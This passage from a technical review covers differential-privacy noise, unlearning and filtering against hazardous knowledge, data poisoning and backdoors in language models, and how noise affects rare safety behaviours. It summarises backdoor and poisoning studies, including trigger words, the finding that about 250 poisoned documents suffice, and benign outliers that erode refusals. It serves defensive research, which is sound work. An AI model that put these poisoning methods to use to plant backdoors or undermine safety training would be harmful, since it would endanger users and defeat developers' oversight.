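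An earlier audit, *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), shows that traces of rare data can be particularly persistent. Wei, Li and colleagues used emails from the energy company Enron, in which the Houston area code 713 appears 135,307 times and the Allentown code 484 only once. They chose a random set of emails to be forgotten, copied it, and changed every area code in the copy to 484. They trained one model with the original set and another with the altered copy, then applied the same unlearning method to each.

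To measure what remained, they tried to tell the forgotten emails apart from emails the model had never seen, then did the same with a model retrained without the forgotten emails. Leakage is the difference in success between the two models, divided by the success on the retrained model. In most combinations of six unlearning methods, three attacks, three datasets and two language models, leakage was at least 20 percent higher for the data with rare details. For example, if ordinary emails had a leakage of 0.20, emails with a rare detail would have at least 0.24. Only the rare detail differed, so it must have caused the increase.

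The usual audit picks examples to forget at random, so it hardly ever includes rare ones. Langevin unlearning, the only method in the comparison that adds noise, balanced privacy and usefulness better than methods without noise, such as gradient ascent. This is evidence that noise can remove the traces of particular examples. It doesn't show that noise removes a dangerous capability, because a model can retain what it learned from documents even when its training on them can no longer be detected.

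### Which method to use

If a developer can describe the hazard before pretraining, filtering has the strongest evidence and the smallest known drawbacks. If the model already exists, unlearning followed by distillation is more likely to last than unlearning alone. Unlearning alone mainly suits models whose parameters stay private. Noise in pretraining makes most sense against hazards that nobody can list and that appear in very few places, and only if the developer can accept a much weaker model. The table's entries for noise are partly inferences from studies of other knowledge.

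| Method | What the developer must know beforehand | Effect on repeated knowledge | Collateral loss | Resistance to relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in pretraining (DP-SGD) | Nothing about the hazard | Weak once thousands of sequences agree | Large, especially for rare facts of every kind | Further training can't recover one sequence's contribution, but new data can probably teach the knowledge |
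| Noise in fine-tuning only | Nothing about the hazard | None on what pretraining taught | Rare lessons in the fine-tuning data, including safety behavior | None, because the knowledge is still there |
| Filtering before pretraining | Which topics are dangerous, and how to recognize them | Strong if the filter catches most copies | None seen on general tests, though the strongest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of documents | Strong through about 10,000 updates, but the model can use dangerous text in a prompt |
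| Unlearning alone | Examples of the hazard and of what to keep | Weaker the more often a fact appears | Varies, and multiple-choice tests can miss it | Weak, and sometimes even harmless text restores the knowledge |
| Unlearning, damage to the weights, then distillation | The same examples, plus plenty of unlabeled text | Depends on how well the first step suppresses it | MMLU 4.88 percent lower in the WMDP test, effect on rare behavior unknown | Close to filtering in small models, and better than unlearning alone on WMDP |

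## Using noise against a few harmful training examples

Training data can also contain examples that teach a model to behave badly. Sometimes an attacker has added them, which is called poisoning. Attackers often use poisoning to create a backdoor, a bad behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A model with a backdoor may refuse every dangerous request in a safety test but comply once someone adds the trigger.

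Since a small number of examples can create a backdoor, noise seems like a natural defense. Experiments on backdoors are also relevant to rare safety behaviors. A backdoor is an unusual response to an unusual input, learned from few examples, and the same is true of the right response to a student who mentions swallowing pills. Most of the evidence so far concerned facts and categories, but these experiments test whether noise can erase a rare behavior.

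### Why noise might help

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, gives the basic argument that differential privacy keeps a model from depending much on any one example, including a poisoned one. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) found that gradients from poisoned data tended to be much longer than the others and to point in different directions. Clipping removes the extra length, and noise makes the difference in direction matter less. In their experiments, DP-SGD weakened targeted attacks that used a single poisoned example and made attacks that used several harder.

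Rare examples that a model handles badly, such as the handwritten 8s, also produce large gradients in unusual directions. They therefore share the features that make poisoned examples vulnerable to DP-SGD.

### The bound for k poisoned examples

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out how much protection the privacy guarantee provides. Their attacker knows all the training data and the training procedure, but not the random noise that a particular run will draw. The attacker may change, add or delete up to k examples. Let the attack cost measure how far the finished model is from what the attacker wants, with zero as the best result for the attacker, and let J be its average over the noise. If δ is zero,

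J(poisoned data) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(clean data).

As in group privacy, each changed example can divide the average cost by at most e^ε, so the attacker must change at least (ln τ)/ε examples to divide the cost by τ. Cutting the cost to a tenth takes at least 24 examples at ε = 0.1, three at ε = 1, and one at ε = 8.

Suppose a model trained on clean data complies with 1 percent of dangerous requests containing the trigger and refuses the rest. If the cost is the refusal rate, the formula limits how far refusals can fall. A second version of the theorem, for costs of zero or below, limits how far compliance can rise. The table is based on whichever limit is stricter.

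| Poisoned examples (k) | Highest possible compliance at ε = 0.1 | At ε = 1 | At ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 20% | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 99.3% | Almost 100% |
| 67 | 99.9% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The bound weakens quickly as k grows because k is in the exponent. DP-SGD has a δ above zero, which weakens the bound further, so with enough examples the attacker's cost could reach zero.

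Ma and colleagues tested attacks on simple private models trained with older methods than DP-SGD. In one test at ε = 1, changing 100 of 1,598 wine records moved the predicted quality of a poor wine well toward the top of the scale. Attacks worked better with more poisoned examples and with a larger ε, but they always achieved less than the bound allows. Ma and colleagues suggest that the bound may overstate the possible damage to any particular private procedure because it covers all of them, or that their attacks may not have been the strongest possible.

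### Early tests on images

The first experiments with images had mixed results. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), the poisoned images were statistically similar to clean ones, so filters did little better than guessing. Noise reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10, but the amount needed to bring it below 15 percent also lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, found a better trade-off against a simpler attack, which used a visible patch as the trigger. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its last layers on CIFAR-10. Without a defense, the model was 91 percent accurate, and the patch worked 98 percent of the time. More noise generally lowered both numbers. When the attacker had poisoned only 10 percent of one class, DP-SGD at ε = 2 kept the attack's success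 rate to 1 percent or less, with accuracy at 89 percent.

At the same noise multiplier, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates), the learning rate and the clipping bound also changed how well the attack worked. The backdoor survived surprisingly well under one combination of strong noise, a small clipping bound and a low learning rate. Razmi and colleagues suspect that under these settings the model could hardly learn what ordinary images look like but still picked up the patch, because it was striking and always the same.

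The best defense in their comparison worked even without noise. Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) trains many separate models on different parts of the data and has them vote on labels for a final model. Discarding images on which too few models agree removes most of the poisoned ones, but the same test would also apply to rare protective examples.

### A trigger word in a language model

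In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) ran a similar test on a much larger model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model from Meta, on 67,349 sentences to classify text as positive or negative. They poisoned some of these sentences by inserting a trigger word and setting the label to the one the attacker wanted. Attack success is the share of test sentences with the trigger that the model gave the attacker's label. A model trained on clean data was 95.76 percent accurate.

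| Poisoned examples | Attack success without DP | Attack success at ε = 8 | Attack success at ε = 1 | Accuracy at ε = 8 | Accuracy at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

With 67 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked almost every time in the ordinary model and almost never in the models trained with DP-SGD. With 673, it worked about half the time in the DP-SGD models, and with 3,367 the noise made hardly any difference. So the attacker needed at most fifty times as many examples to do about as well against DP-SGD as against ordinary training. The stricter privacy budget gave little extra protection but lowered accuracy much more, by up to 7.6 points at ε = 1 compared with 2.0 at ε = 8.

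Waheed and colleagues use Ma and colleagues' bound to explain the pattern. The bound does predict that protection fades as the number of poisoned examples grows, but it is too weak to explain these results. At ε = 8, it rules out almost nothing even for a single poisoned example, yet 67 poisoned examples had almost no effect. The protection must have come from how clipping and noise acted on these particular gradients. A developer could measure this protection but could not prove it from ε.

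The same experiment included a defense called ONION, which deletes words that a language model rates as unlikely in context. It kept attack success between 7 and 8 percent at every number of poisoned examples and lowered accuracy by about two points. ONION was less effective than DP-SGD against 67 poisoned examples but far more effective against 673 or more. A defense that detects the harmful content, as ONION and filtering for hazardous knowledge do, doesn't weaken when that content is repeated. But ONION would probably miss a trigger made of ordinary words in a natural order.

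Waheed and colleagues also point to studies that disagree with theirs. According to their summary, Hong and colleagues attributed the benefit to clipping alone, at privacy budgets too loose to provide a useful guarantee. A 2021 workshop paper by Matthew Jagielski and Alina Oprea found that private models can be more vulnerable to poisoning than ordinary ones, because noise and poisoning reduce accuracy on the same records. Both studies used small networks or simpler models.

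The type of attack may explain part of the conflict. An attack meant only to make a model less accurate could benefit from noise, because noise has already weakened the model on rare examples. But a backdoor requires the model to learn something new, which noise makes harder. The tests with repeated phone numbers suggest that clipping without noise only slows the learning of rare material.

A sentiment classifier has only two answers, so its backdoor is much simpler than most behavior developers care about. Each poisoned sentence contained the same trigger word and taught the same label, so their gradients were probably very similar. Examples of a varied safety behavior would have less similar gradients, so noise might erase more than 67 of them.

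### A few hundred documents are enough

Without noise, the number of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor barely depends on the amount of clean data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create it, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of their training data.

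Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in a safety behavior. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed the request. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and changed little when they raised the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000. In separate experiments, further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training, and they did not use DP-SGD.

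A guarantee that covers one unit at a time does not meaningfully limit the effect of 250 documents. They averaged 1,680 tokens each, so they would fill about 410 of VaultGemma's 1,024-token sequences. At VaultGemma's ε of 2, the guarantee already permits almost any outcome for three sequences. In practice, the noise might still keep the model from learning the backdoor. By the earlier estimate, 410 sequences that all push the model in the same direction would have a push-to-noise ratio of about 9, well below the ratio of around 100 at which GPT-2 began to learn invented facts. This comparison is rough because a backdoor that produces gibberish may be easier to learn than a fact.

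Noise might also make dilution useful again. If a developer made the dataset ten times larger but kept the batch size and noise multiplier the same, the ratio would fall, and an attacker would need about three times as many documents instead of the same number. This advantage would disappear if the developer also made the batches ten times larger.

A larger unit of privacy could also help. If the unit is a website and one site supplied all 250 documents, DP-SGD would clip them together, and the guarantee would cover them as a single item. An attacker could avoid this by spreading the documents across many sites. Clipping by site would also reduce the influence of trustworthy sites.

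In ordinary training, a few hundred examples can apparently teach a narrow behavior to a model of any size in this range. A developer who relies on that might write only a few hundred safety examples for a private training run, where they could have almost no effect.

### Harmless examples that weaken safety

Some training examples can damage a safety behavior without containing anything harmful. In *Benign Samples Matter!*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed harmful content from public instruction datasets, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 of the remaining examples. They chose outliers, largely by the length of each example's gradient. They then had another model score the fine-tuned model's answers to 330 harmful requests, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

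The average score was 1.18 before fine-tuning. Training on 100 random examples from Dolly, one of the datasets, left it at 1.21, but training on 100 outliers from Dolly raised it to 3.71, slightly worse than the 3.55 from training on openly harmful examples. Moderation tools rarely flagged the outliers. The damage mostly persisted after Guan and colleagues trained the model further on ordinary data, and it also appeared when outliers made up only 1 percent of a larger dataset. *GradShield* (2026) points out that measured safety is very sensitive to small choices in evaluation, so the exact scores depend on the test.

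DP-SGD seems well suited to this problem because it limits how much each example can influence an update, and these examples stand out for their large influence. If outliers make up 1 percent of a dataset, they could supply only a small part of each update, although outliers that push the model in the same direction could still add up. If the dataset consists entirely of 100 outliers, there are no other examples to dilute them, and enough noise to suppress all 100 would probably keep the model from learning anything from the data.

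There appears to be no published test of DP-SGD against these outliers. Guan and colleagues tried moderation tools, adding safety examples, and a method called Lisa that alternates between the user's data and safety data. Adding as few as five safety examples consistently reduced the damage, but Lisa did not reliably prevent it. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes other methods that try to keep the parameters most important for safety nearly constant. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) combines two ways of making a model more robust before users fine-tune it, and reports a trade-off in which no single option is best.

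### Giving harmful examples less weight

A developer can also reduce the influence of harmful examples instead of limiting every example equally. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) does this using the model's own safety training. The method is meant for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data.

For each customer example, with prompt x and answer y, the method compares how probable the model finds that answer and a standard refusal:

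score = ln(probability of y given x / probability of the refusal given x).

A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will usually give harmful examples a low score. The method then converts the scores in a batch into weights that add up to 1, each proportional to e^(score/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. With τ = 1, if two ordinary examples each score 2 and a harmful one scores −2, the ordinary ones each get about 49.5 percent of the weight and the harmful one gets about 1 percent.

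Two changes to the earlier safety training support this weighting. One makes the loss on harmful examples nearly flat around the model's current parameters, so their gradients are small when fine-tuning begins. The other trains the model to keep preferring refusals after harmful updates have slightly changed its parameters.

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 80 percent of them math problems and 20 percent harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave harmful responses to 23.9 percent of test prompts. This fell to 13.0 percent with the flatter loss, 4.4 percent after adding the weights, and 1.2 percent after also adding the refusal training. Accuracy on math problems, the customer's task, rose from 10.9 to 15.1 percent. The defense was less successful with AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, where 24.2 percent of responses were still harmful, compared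 with 11.4 percent for Lisa. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare their method with DP-SGD.

The weights are only as good as the model's judgment of what to refuse. The outliers that Guan and colleagues found look harmless, so a model would probably not favor a refusal, and they might keep their full weight. The weights could also suppress a good example on a sensitive subject. If a customer's data show how to help someone who has taken an overdose, and the model is more likely to refuse than to discuss it, the method would treat that example as harmful. DP-SGD doesn't take content into account, so it avoids such mistakes but also can't spare good examples.

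### Protective examples get the same treatment

Suppose a dataset contains 67 examples of complying with dangerous requests after a trigger, and 67 of stopping homework help when a student mentions swallowing pills. If the two sets have gradients of similar length that are equally well aligned within each set, clipping and noise will weaken both behaviors equally. Noise could also cancel a remedy that needs only a few examples. Five safety examples helped in experiments by Guan and colleagues, but their effect would be among the easiest to erase.

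A model's earlier training can break this symmetry. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, the data contained as many refusals without the trigger as harmful answers with it. The refusals would probably have survived noise better than the harmful answers, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already learned to refuse before the experiment but had never seen the trigger. An unusual protective response that no earlier training supports would be as vulnerable to noise as the backdoor.

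Noise is therefore most promising when the untrusted data come in a later training stage than the safety examples. A company could teach safety behavior without noise and then use DP-SGD only when it fine-tunes the model on customers' data. The noise would limit how much a few harmful customer examples could change the model, and the experiments with GPT-J suggest that it would preserve most of what the model had already learned. If the safety examples and the untrusted data are in the same dataset, the company has to identify the safety examples and treat them differently, so it loses the main advantage of noise, which is not having to identify the harmful examples.

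## What happens to safety behavior trained with noise

No published experiment seems to have taught a language model a rare safety behavior with DP-SGD and then tested that behavior separately. Several research groups have added noise to alignment, the training that fits a model to human preferences, but they mostly report average scores. Any claim about how noise affects the response to the student with the pills is therefore an inference. The best evidence comes from those averages, a nearly direct test on a medical chatbot, and research on whether a model's safety behaviors depend on the same internal features.

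### Noise at each stage of alignment

In *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023) developed a private version of the usual three stages of alignment: fine-tuning on example responses, training a reward model on people's preferences, and reinforcement learning. They used DP-SGD in every stage, with separate data for each.

Adding noise only in the last stage, reinforcement learning, would not give their method its privacy guarantee. The accounting for DP-SGD assumes that each update depends on a small random batch, but a reward model trained without noise would make every update depend on the whole preference dataset. With this method, a rare judgment therefore has to survive noise in both reward model training and reinforcement learning.

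One task was to summarize Reddit posts in the way people prefer. The table gives the average reward for three sizes of GPT-2.

| Model | Before training | Example responses, ε = 4 | Example responses, no DP | All stages, ε = 4 | All stages, no DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 1.53 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.76 |
| GPT-2 Large | −0.06 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 1.06 | 1.49 |

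Noise did little harm while the models learned from examples. It did much more in the preference stages, which added only 20 to 57 percent as much reward as they did without noise. The true gap is probably smaller, because the reward model that scored all the summaries was also the one used to train the models without noise. Still, a developer who teaches a safety behavior only through comparisons may be taking a bigger risk than one who also writes demonstrations. Wu and colleagues tested film reviews and summaries, and did not measure safety or rare cases.

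Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested larger models in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*. Their best private version of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had an average reward of 1.88 at ε = 3, compared with 1.87 without privacy, so noise didn't seem to lower the reward. These results deserve caution because the model scored higher at ε = 0 (1.60), where it can't learn anything from the data, than at ε = 1 (1.49). The published algorithm also clips the gradient of the whole batch instead of each example's gradient. If the code does the same, it doesn't limit any one example's share of an update, and we can learn little from the experiment about what DP-SGD does to rare examples. The 300 test prompts covered facts, reasoning, summaries and creative writing, so the average reward doesn't measure safety.

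Another option is to add noise only to the reward model. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) does this and never updates the language model. The existing model writes several responses, and the private reward model picks the best. On a small Gemma model and Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless responses, this worked better than earlier private methods at every ε the researchers tried. One reason is that adding noise to the language model's updates can make it worse.

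Picking the best of several responses helps with a rare safety behavior only if the model already writes a good response sometimes. If it responded well to the student with the pills one time in fifty, eight attempts would include a good response only about 15 percent of the time, however accurate the reward model was.

### Hiding only the preference

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs without a reward model. Each example has a prompt x, a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂. For either response y, let

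r(y) = β · ln(probability of y under the model / probability of y under a frozen copy from before training),

where β is a constant. The loss is −ln s(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). It falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

An update moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ψ · v. The vector v is the direction that makes the preferred response, y₁, more probable relative to y₂. The factor ψ = s(r(y₂) − r(y₁)) scales the update. It starts at 0.5 and approaches zero as y₁ becomes more probable relative to y₂.

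Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, first tried ordinary DP-SGD on this loss. It hardly worked, even at a loose ε of 16, and changing the clipping bound made no clear difference. They then designed PrivDPO, which protects much less. It treats the prompt and both responses as public and hides only which response the annotator preferred. Reversing that preference changes ψ to ψ − 1 and leaves v alone, so PrivDPO needs to randomize only one number per pair:

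1. Compute ψ for the pair, and set a = 1/(e^ε − 1).
2. With probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), replace ψ with ψ + a. Otherwise, replace it with ψ − 1 − a.
3. Multiply the pair's loss by the new value divided by the old one.
4. Average the losses in the batch and update the model as usual, using each pair only once.

At ε = 1 and ψ = 0.5, the pair pushes the model with strength 1.08, toward the preferred response about 73 percent of the time and away from it about 27 percent of the time. The average push is 0.5 toward the preferred response, as in ordinary DPO. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the same two pushes would be possible with their probabilities swapped, so seeing one push reveals little about the choice.

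The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. Reward accuracy is the share of test pairs on which training favored the response people preferred, so 50 percent is chance. The reward margin is the average of r(y₁) − r(y₂).

| Method | What the guarantee covers | ε | Reward accuracy | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | The whole example | 16 | 55% | 0.01 |
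| PrivDPO | The preference only | 0.5 | 59.4% | 0.154 |
| PrivDPO | The preference only | 1 | 63.6% | 0.316 |
| Ordinary DPO | Nothing | None | 64.8% | 0.393 |

These averages partly reflect safety, because some of the pairs compare a harmless response with a harmful one. GPT-4.1 also judged the models' own responses on helpfulness and harmlessness together. The main results don't include a separate score for refusals or for any rare kind of prompt.

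PrivDPO should preserve the effect of rare examples better than DP-SGD does, although nobody has tested this. It doesn't clip gradients, so a pair that the model handles badly can still have a large effect. It also adds randomness only along the directions v of the pairs. A single pair about the student with the pills would still train the model toward the wrong response 27 percent of the time at ε = 1 and 38 percent at ε = 0.5. With twelve such pairs of equal strength at ε = 1, the chance that most of them do so is about 2 percent.

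The stage before PrivDPO is more worrying. Developers usually begin by training on the preferred responses, but that would reveal the preferences, so Jiang and colleagues train equally on the preferred and rejected responses. If the rejected response to the student continues with the homework, this stage trains the model on that response as much as on the good one, and only the randomized stage trains it to tell them apart.

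Because PrivDPO treats the text as public, it also lacks the other possible benefit of noise, which is to limit how much hazardous knowledge the model can learn from a response.

### Steering a model's activations

Steering changes a model's activations as it runs, without changing its parameters. In *PSA*, Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025) made a private version. They start with prompts that each have two completions, one that shows a target behavior and one that shows the opposite. For each prompt, they subtract the second completion's activations from the first's. They clip this difference to length C and divide it by C, so its length is at most 1. They then average the differences over all n prompts and add Gaussian noise to every entry to get the steering vector. While the model writes, they add this vector to its activations at five middle layers. They add noise only once, when making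 the vector, so the model can answer any number of questions without weakening the privacy guarantee.

Goel and colleagues scored seven behaviors separately, which is more informative than a single average. The table shows three of them for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Accuracy is the share of two-choice questions on which the steered model chose the target behavior. For sycophancy, the target behavior is the undesirable one. Noise levels are standard deviations of the noise in the averaged vector.

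| Target behavior | Prompts | ε at noise 0.02 | Accuracy at noise 0.02 | Accuracy at noise 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | 408 | 4.7 | 73.4% | 70.0% |
| Accepting correction by people | 290 | 6.6 | 88.4% | 81.4% |
| Sycophancy (agreeing to please the user) | 1,000 | 2.0 | 68.1% | 60.3% |

Refusal held up better than most of the other behaviors, but probably little of it came from steering. When GPT-4 rated free-form answers for refusal on a scale of 0 to 10, the model scored 7.86 without steering, 7.98 with ordinary steering and 7.88 with private steering. Serious damage can also fail to show up in multiple-choice scores. At a noise level of 0.06, a model steered toward sycophancy responded to a question about the capital of France with a string of other questions about France.

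Llama-2-7B has 4,096 activations per layer, so at the 0.02 setting the noise vector has a length of about 1.3, while the averaged differences have a length of at most 1. Steering still works because the noise is spread over thousands of directions and the signal lies mostly in one. If the differences from all 408 refusal prompts point in the same direction, the signal is 50 times as strong as the noise in that direction. A signal found in only four of the prompts is at most half as strong as the noise.

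Goel and colleagues did not report results for rare kinds of requests within a behavior. Even without noise, steering is a poor way to teach such cases, because it adds the same vector whatever the user asks. It can make a model more likely to refuse in general, but it can't teach the model to give a particular response in a particular emergency.

### A medical chatbot that should recognize emergencies

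*PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) came closest to testing a rare safety behavior. Bhujel trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on doctor-patient conversations, using DP-SGD in all three stages, and checked how often the resulting chatbots directed people to urgent care. To create preference pairs without paying clinicians, Bhujel paired the real doctor's answer, as the preferred response, with a rejected response from a language model instructed to answer as a non-expert.

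The table shows emergency escalation, measured by automated rules on 500 prompts, and accuracy on 500 yes/no/maybe biomedical questions.

| Version of the model | ε | Emergency escalation | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the answer is yes | Accuracy where the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | None | 5.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on examples | None | 4.6% | 64.2% | 83.3% | 52.6% |
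| Private fine-tuning on examples | 1 | 3.8% | 55.4% | 97.5% | 4.6% |
| Private fine-tuning on examples | 7 | 3.8% | 55.0% | 95.3% | 5.8% |
| All stages private | 1 | 4.4% | 55.2% | 97.1% | 4.6% |
| All stages private | 7 | 4.4% | 54.6% | 95.3% | 4.6% |

The figures are too weak to support Bhujel's conclusion that noise does not impair the recognition of urgent cases. Ordinary fine-tuning did not raise the escalation rate, so there is no sign that training had taught the model anything about emergencies that noise could erase. If the percentages refer to all 500 prompts, the models' counts range only from 19 to 25 responses, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. A rate of 5 percent could mean either that a model handled a few emergencies almost perfectly or that it handled many badly.

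Three other language models also rated the chatbots' answers for safety. The version trained privately at every stage, at ε = 7, averaged 3.1, compared with 2.53 for ordinary fine-tuning on examples. But only the private version had also gone through preference training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

The yes-or-no questions are more revealing, although they don't measure safety. Before fine-tuning, the model answered yes to nearly everything. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it to say no in about half the cases where it should, but the private models changed little. Noise seems to have kept fine-tuning from correcting the model's existing preference for yes, which Bhujel instead describes as a side effect of noise.

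Overall accuracy hid most of this difference. It was only 9 to 11 points lower in the private models, while accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "no" was at least 40 points lower, even though these made up about a third of all questions.

### Refusal that the model learned earlier

A safety behavior is more likely to survive noisy training if the model learned it beforehand. *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (2024) includes a test with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, which already refused many harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned it to summarize 14,732 chat conversations, some of which contained cursing or harassment. They then sent it 100 harmful queries, with and without an instruction to behave safely.

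| Version of Mixtral | Harmful queries answered, no safety instruction | Harmful queries answered, short safety instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36% | 1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64% | 38% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 48% | 9% |

Both kinds of fine-tuning weakened refusal, but private fine-tuning weakened it less. The private model refused at most 2 percent of harmless queries, so it did not do better by refusing everything. The researchers suggest that DP limited the influence of the unsafe conversations. The private model may also have changed less in every respect, as GPT-J did when Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned it with noise.

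The test supports teaching safety first and adding noise later, but it doesn't show that a model can learn to refuse from noisy training. The result is also a single average over 100 harmful queries, so a few unusual kinds of refusal could have disappeared without changing it much.

### Shared or case-specific

How much noise a rare safety behavior can survive depends on what the model can learn only from examples of that behavior. If ordinary conversations already teach the model to notice danger and drop the current task, its response to the student with the pills could survive about as much noise as common responses do, even if the noise erased the effect of every example of that response.

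If the response instead depends on something found only in those dozen examples, noise should remove it first, while common refusals still appear intact. Noise had the same effect on the handwritten 8s in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments and on the unusual images in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

Refusal is the best candidate for a shared behavior. Goel and colleagues built their method on earlier evidence that models represent traits like refusal as single directions in their activations. They cite *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a 2024 paper by Andy Arditi and colleagues. If one direction controls refusal for requests about bombs, fraud and poisons, every example of refusal helps train it, and a rare kind of dangerous request only has to activate it.

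The steering results are consistent with this. Averaging over hundreds of different requests produces a vector that changes the model's behavior, which would not happen if each request relied on a separate mechanism. Making steering private also reduced performance less in larger models. Goel and colleagues suspect that these models have already learned enough about the desired behavior to depend less on the demonstrations.

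Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for something similar in the parameters of five Llama and Qwen models. They found the main directions of the parameter change that alignment had produced. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 math problems or 4,000 harmful conversations, and kept only the part of each new change that lay along those directions.

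The directions strengthened whatever the new data taught, improving math after math training and increasing harmfulness after harmful training. If they were specific to safety, they should have mattered more for the harmful training than for the math. When the researchers mixed harmful conversations into the math data and removed the same directions from the resulting change in the model, both harmfulness and the math score fell. Similarly, the activations for harmful and harmless prompts occupied overlapping regions.

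This finding and the existence of a refusal direction can both hold. A direction can control refusal and also serve other purposes. Refusal is also only one part of safety, and a simple pattern in a model's activations can exist without an equally simple one in its parameters.

Ordinary training and safety training change the model along many of the same directions, so ordinary data can help maintain safety behavior. It can also weaken that behavior, and clipping limits how much a few rare examples can counteract this. The overlap also suggests that a developer can't protect safety behavior by finding the part of the parameters that holds it and keeping noise out. However, Ponkshe and colleagues used broad collections of harmful requests, so their results don't show where a model stores a response learned from only a dozen examples.

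### How far alignment training carries over

Ordinary alignment training gives mixed evidence about sharing. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, training a Claude model to advise users on ethical dilemmas improved its conduct when it faced dilemmas itself, which strongly supports sharing. But harmlessness training in chat transferred better to agentic tasks when the training examples included tool definitions, so a difference in setting can limit transfer.

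Training on broad lessons, such as how to reason about an ethical problem, may carry over to new situations better than training on particular situations. These experiments did not use DP noise, which could reduce this carryover by weakening the broad lessons as well.

Most rare safety behaviors probably combine shared and case-specific parts. When the student mentions the pills, the model has to notice the danger, stop the homework and give the right advice for an overdose. Many other conversations teach it to notice distress, so that part should survive moderate noise. But stopping the homework goes against what most homework conversations teach, and the right advice depends on medical details that may appear in few examples. The model could plausibly express concern, give vague or wrong advice and return to the algebra.

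Plain refusals of dangerous requests should survive noise best, since they have many training examples and apparently share a mechanism. That mechanism can also cause harm when the model should not refuse. For example, a few training examples might show the assistant telling a frightened parent what to do after a child has swallowed a household poison, while thousands of others teach it to refuse questions about poisons. Training with noise may erase the exception but preserve the general lesson, so the model would refuse to help the parent. A test that counted all refusals as safe would miss this failure.

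## Keeping rare safety examples effective

Noise can weaken a safety example only if the developer adds noise while training on it, which is often unnecessary. A public first-aid guide contains nobody's records, and neither does a conversation that a clinician invented to show how to respond to a student who has swallowed pills. The developer can train on such material in a separate stage without noise. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) warn in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* that private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data, but this limit is convenient for safety data that doesn't need the protection.

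Real crisis transcripts need protection, and so do invented examples that closely follow one person's transcript, because they can carry that person's details into the noiseless stage. If the noise is meant to suppress poisoned examples or hazardous knowledge, training on the safety data in a separate noiseless stage also works, as long as the developer trusts that data.

### Before or after the private stage

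If safety training comes first, the private stage can erode it. Harmful data causes the worst losses. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 72 to 79 percent of the time after harmful fine-tuning, and a larger Qwen model was no more resistant.

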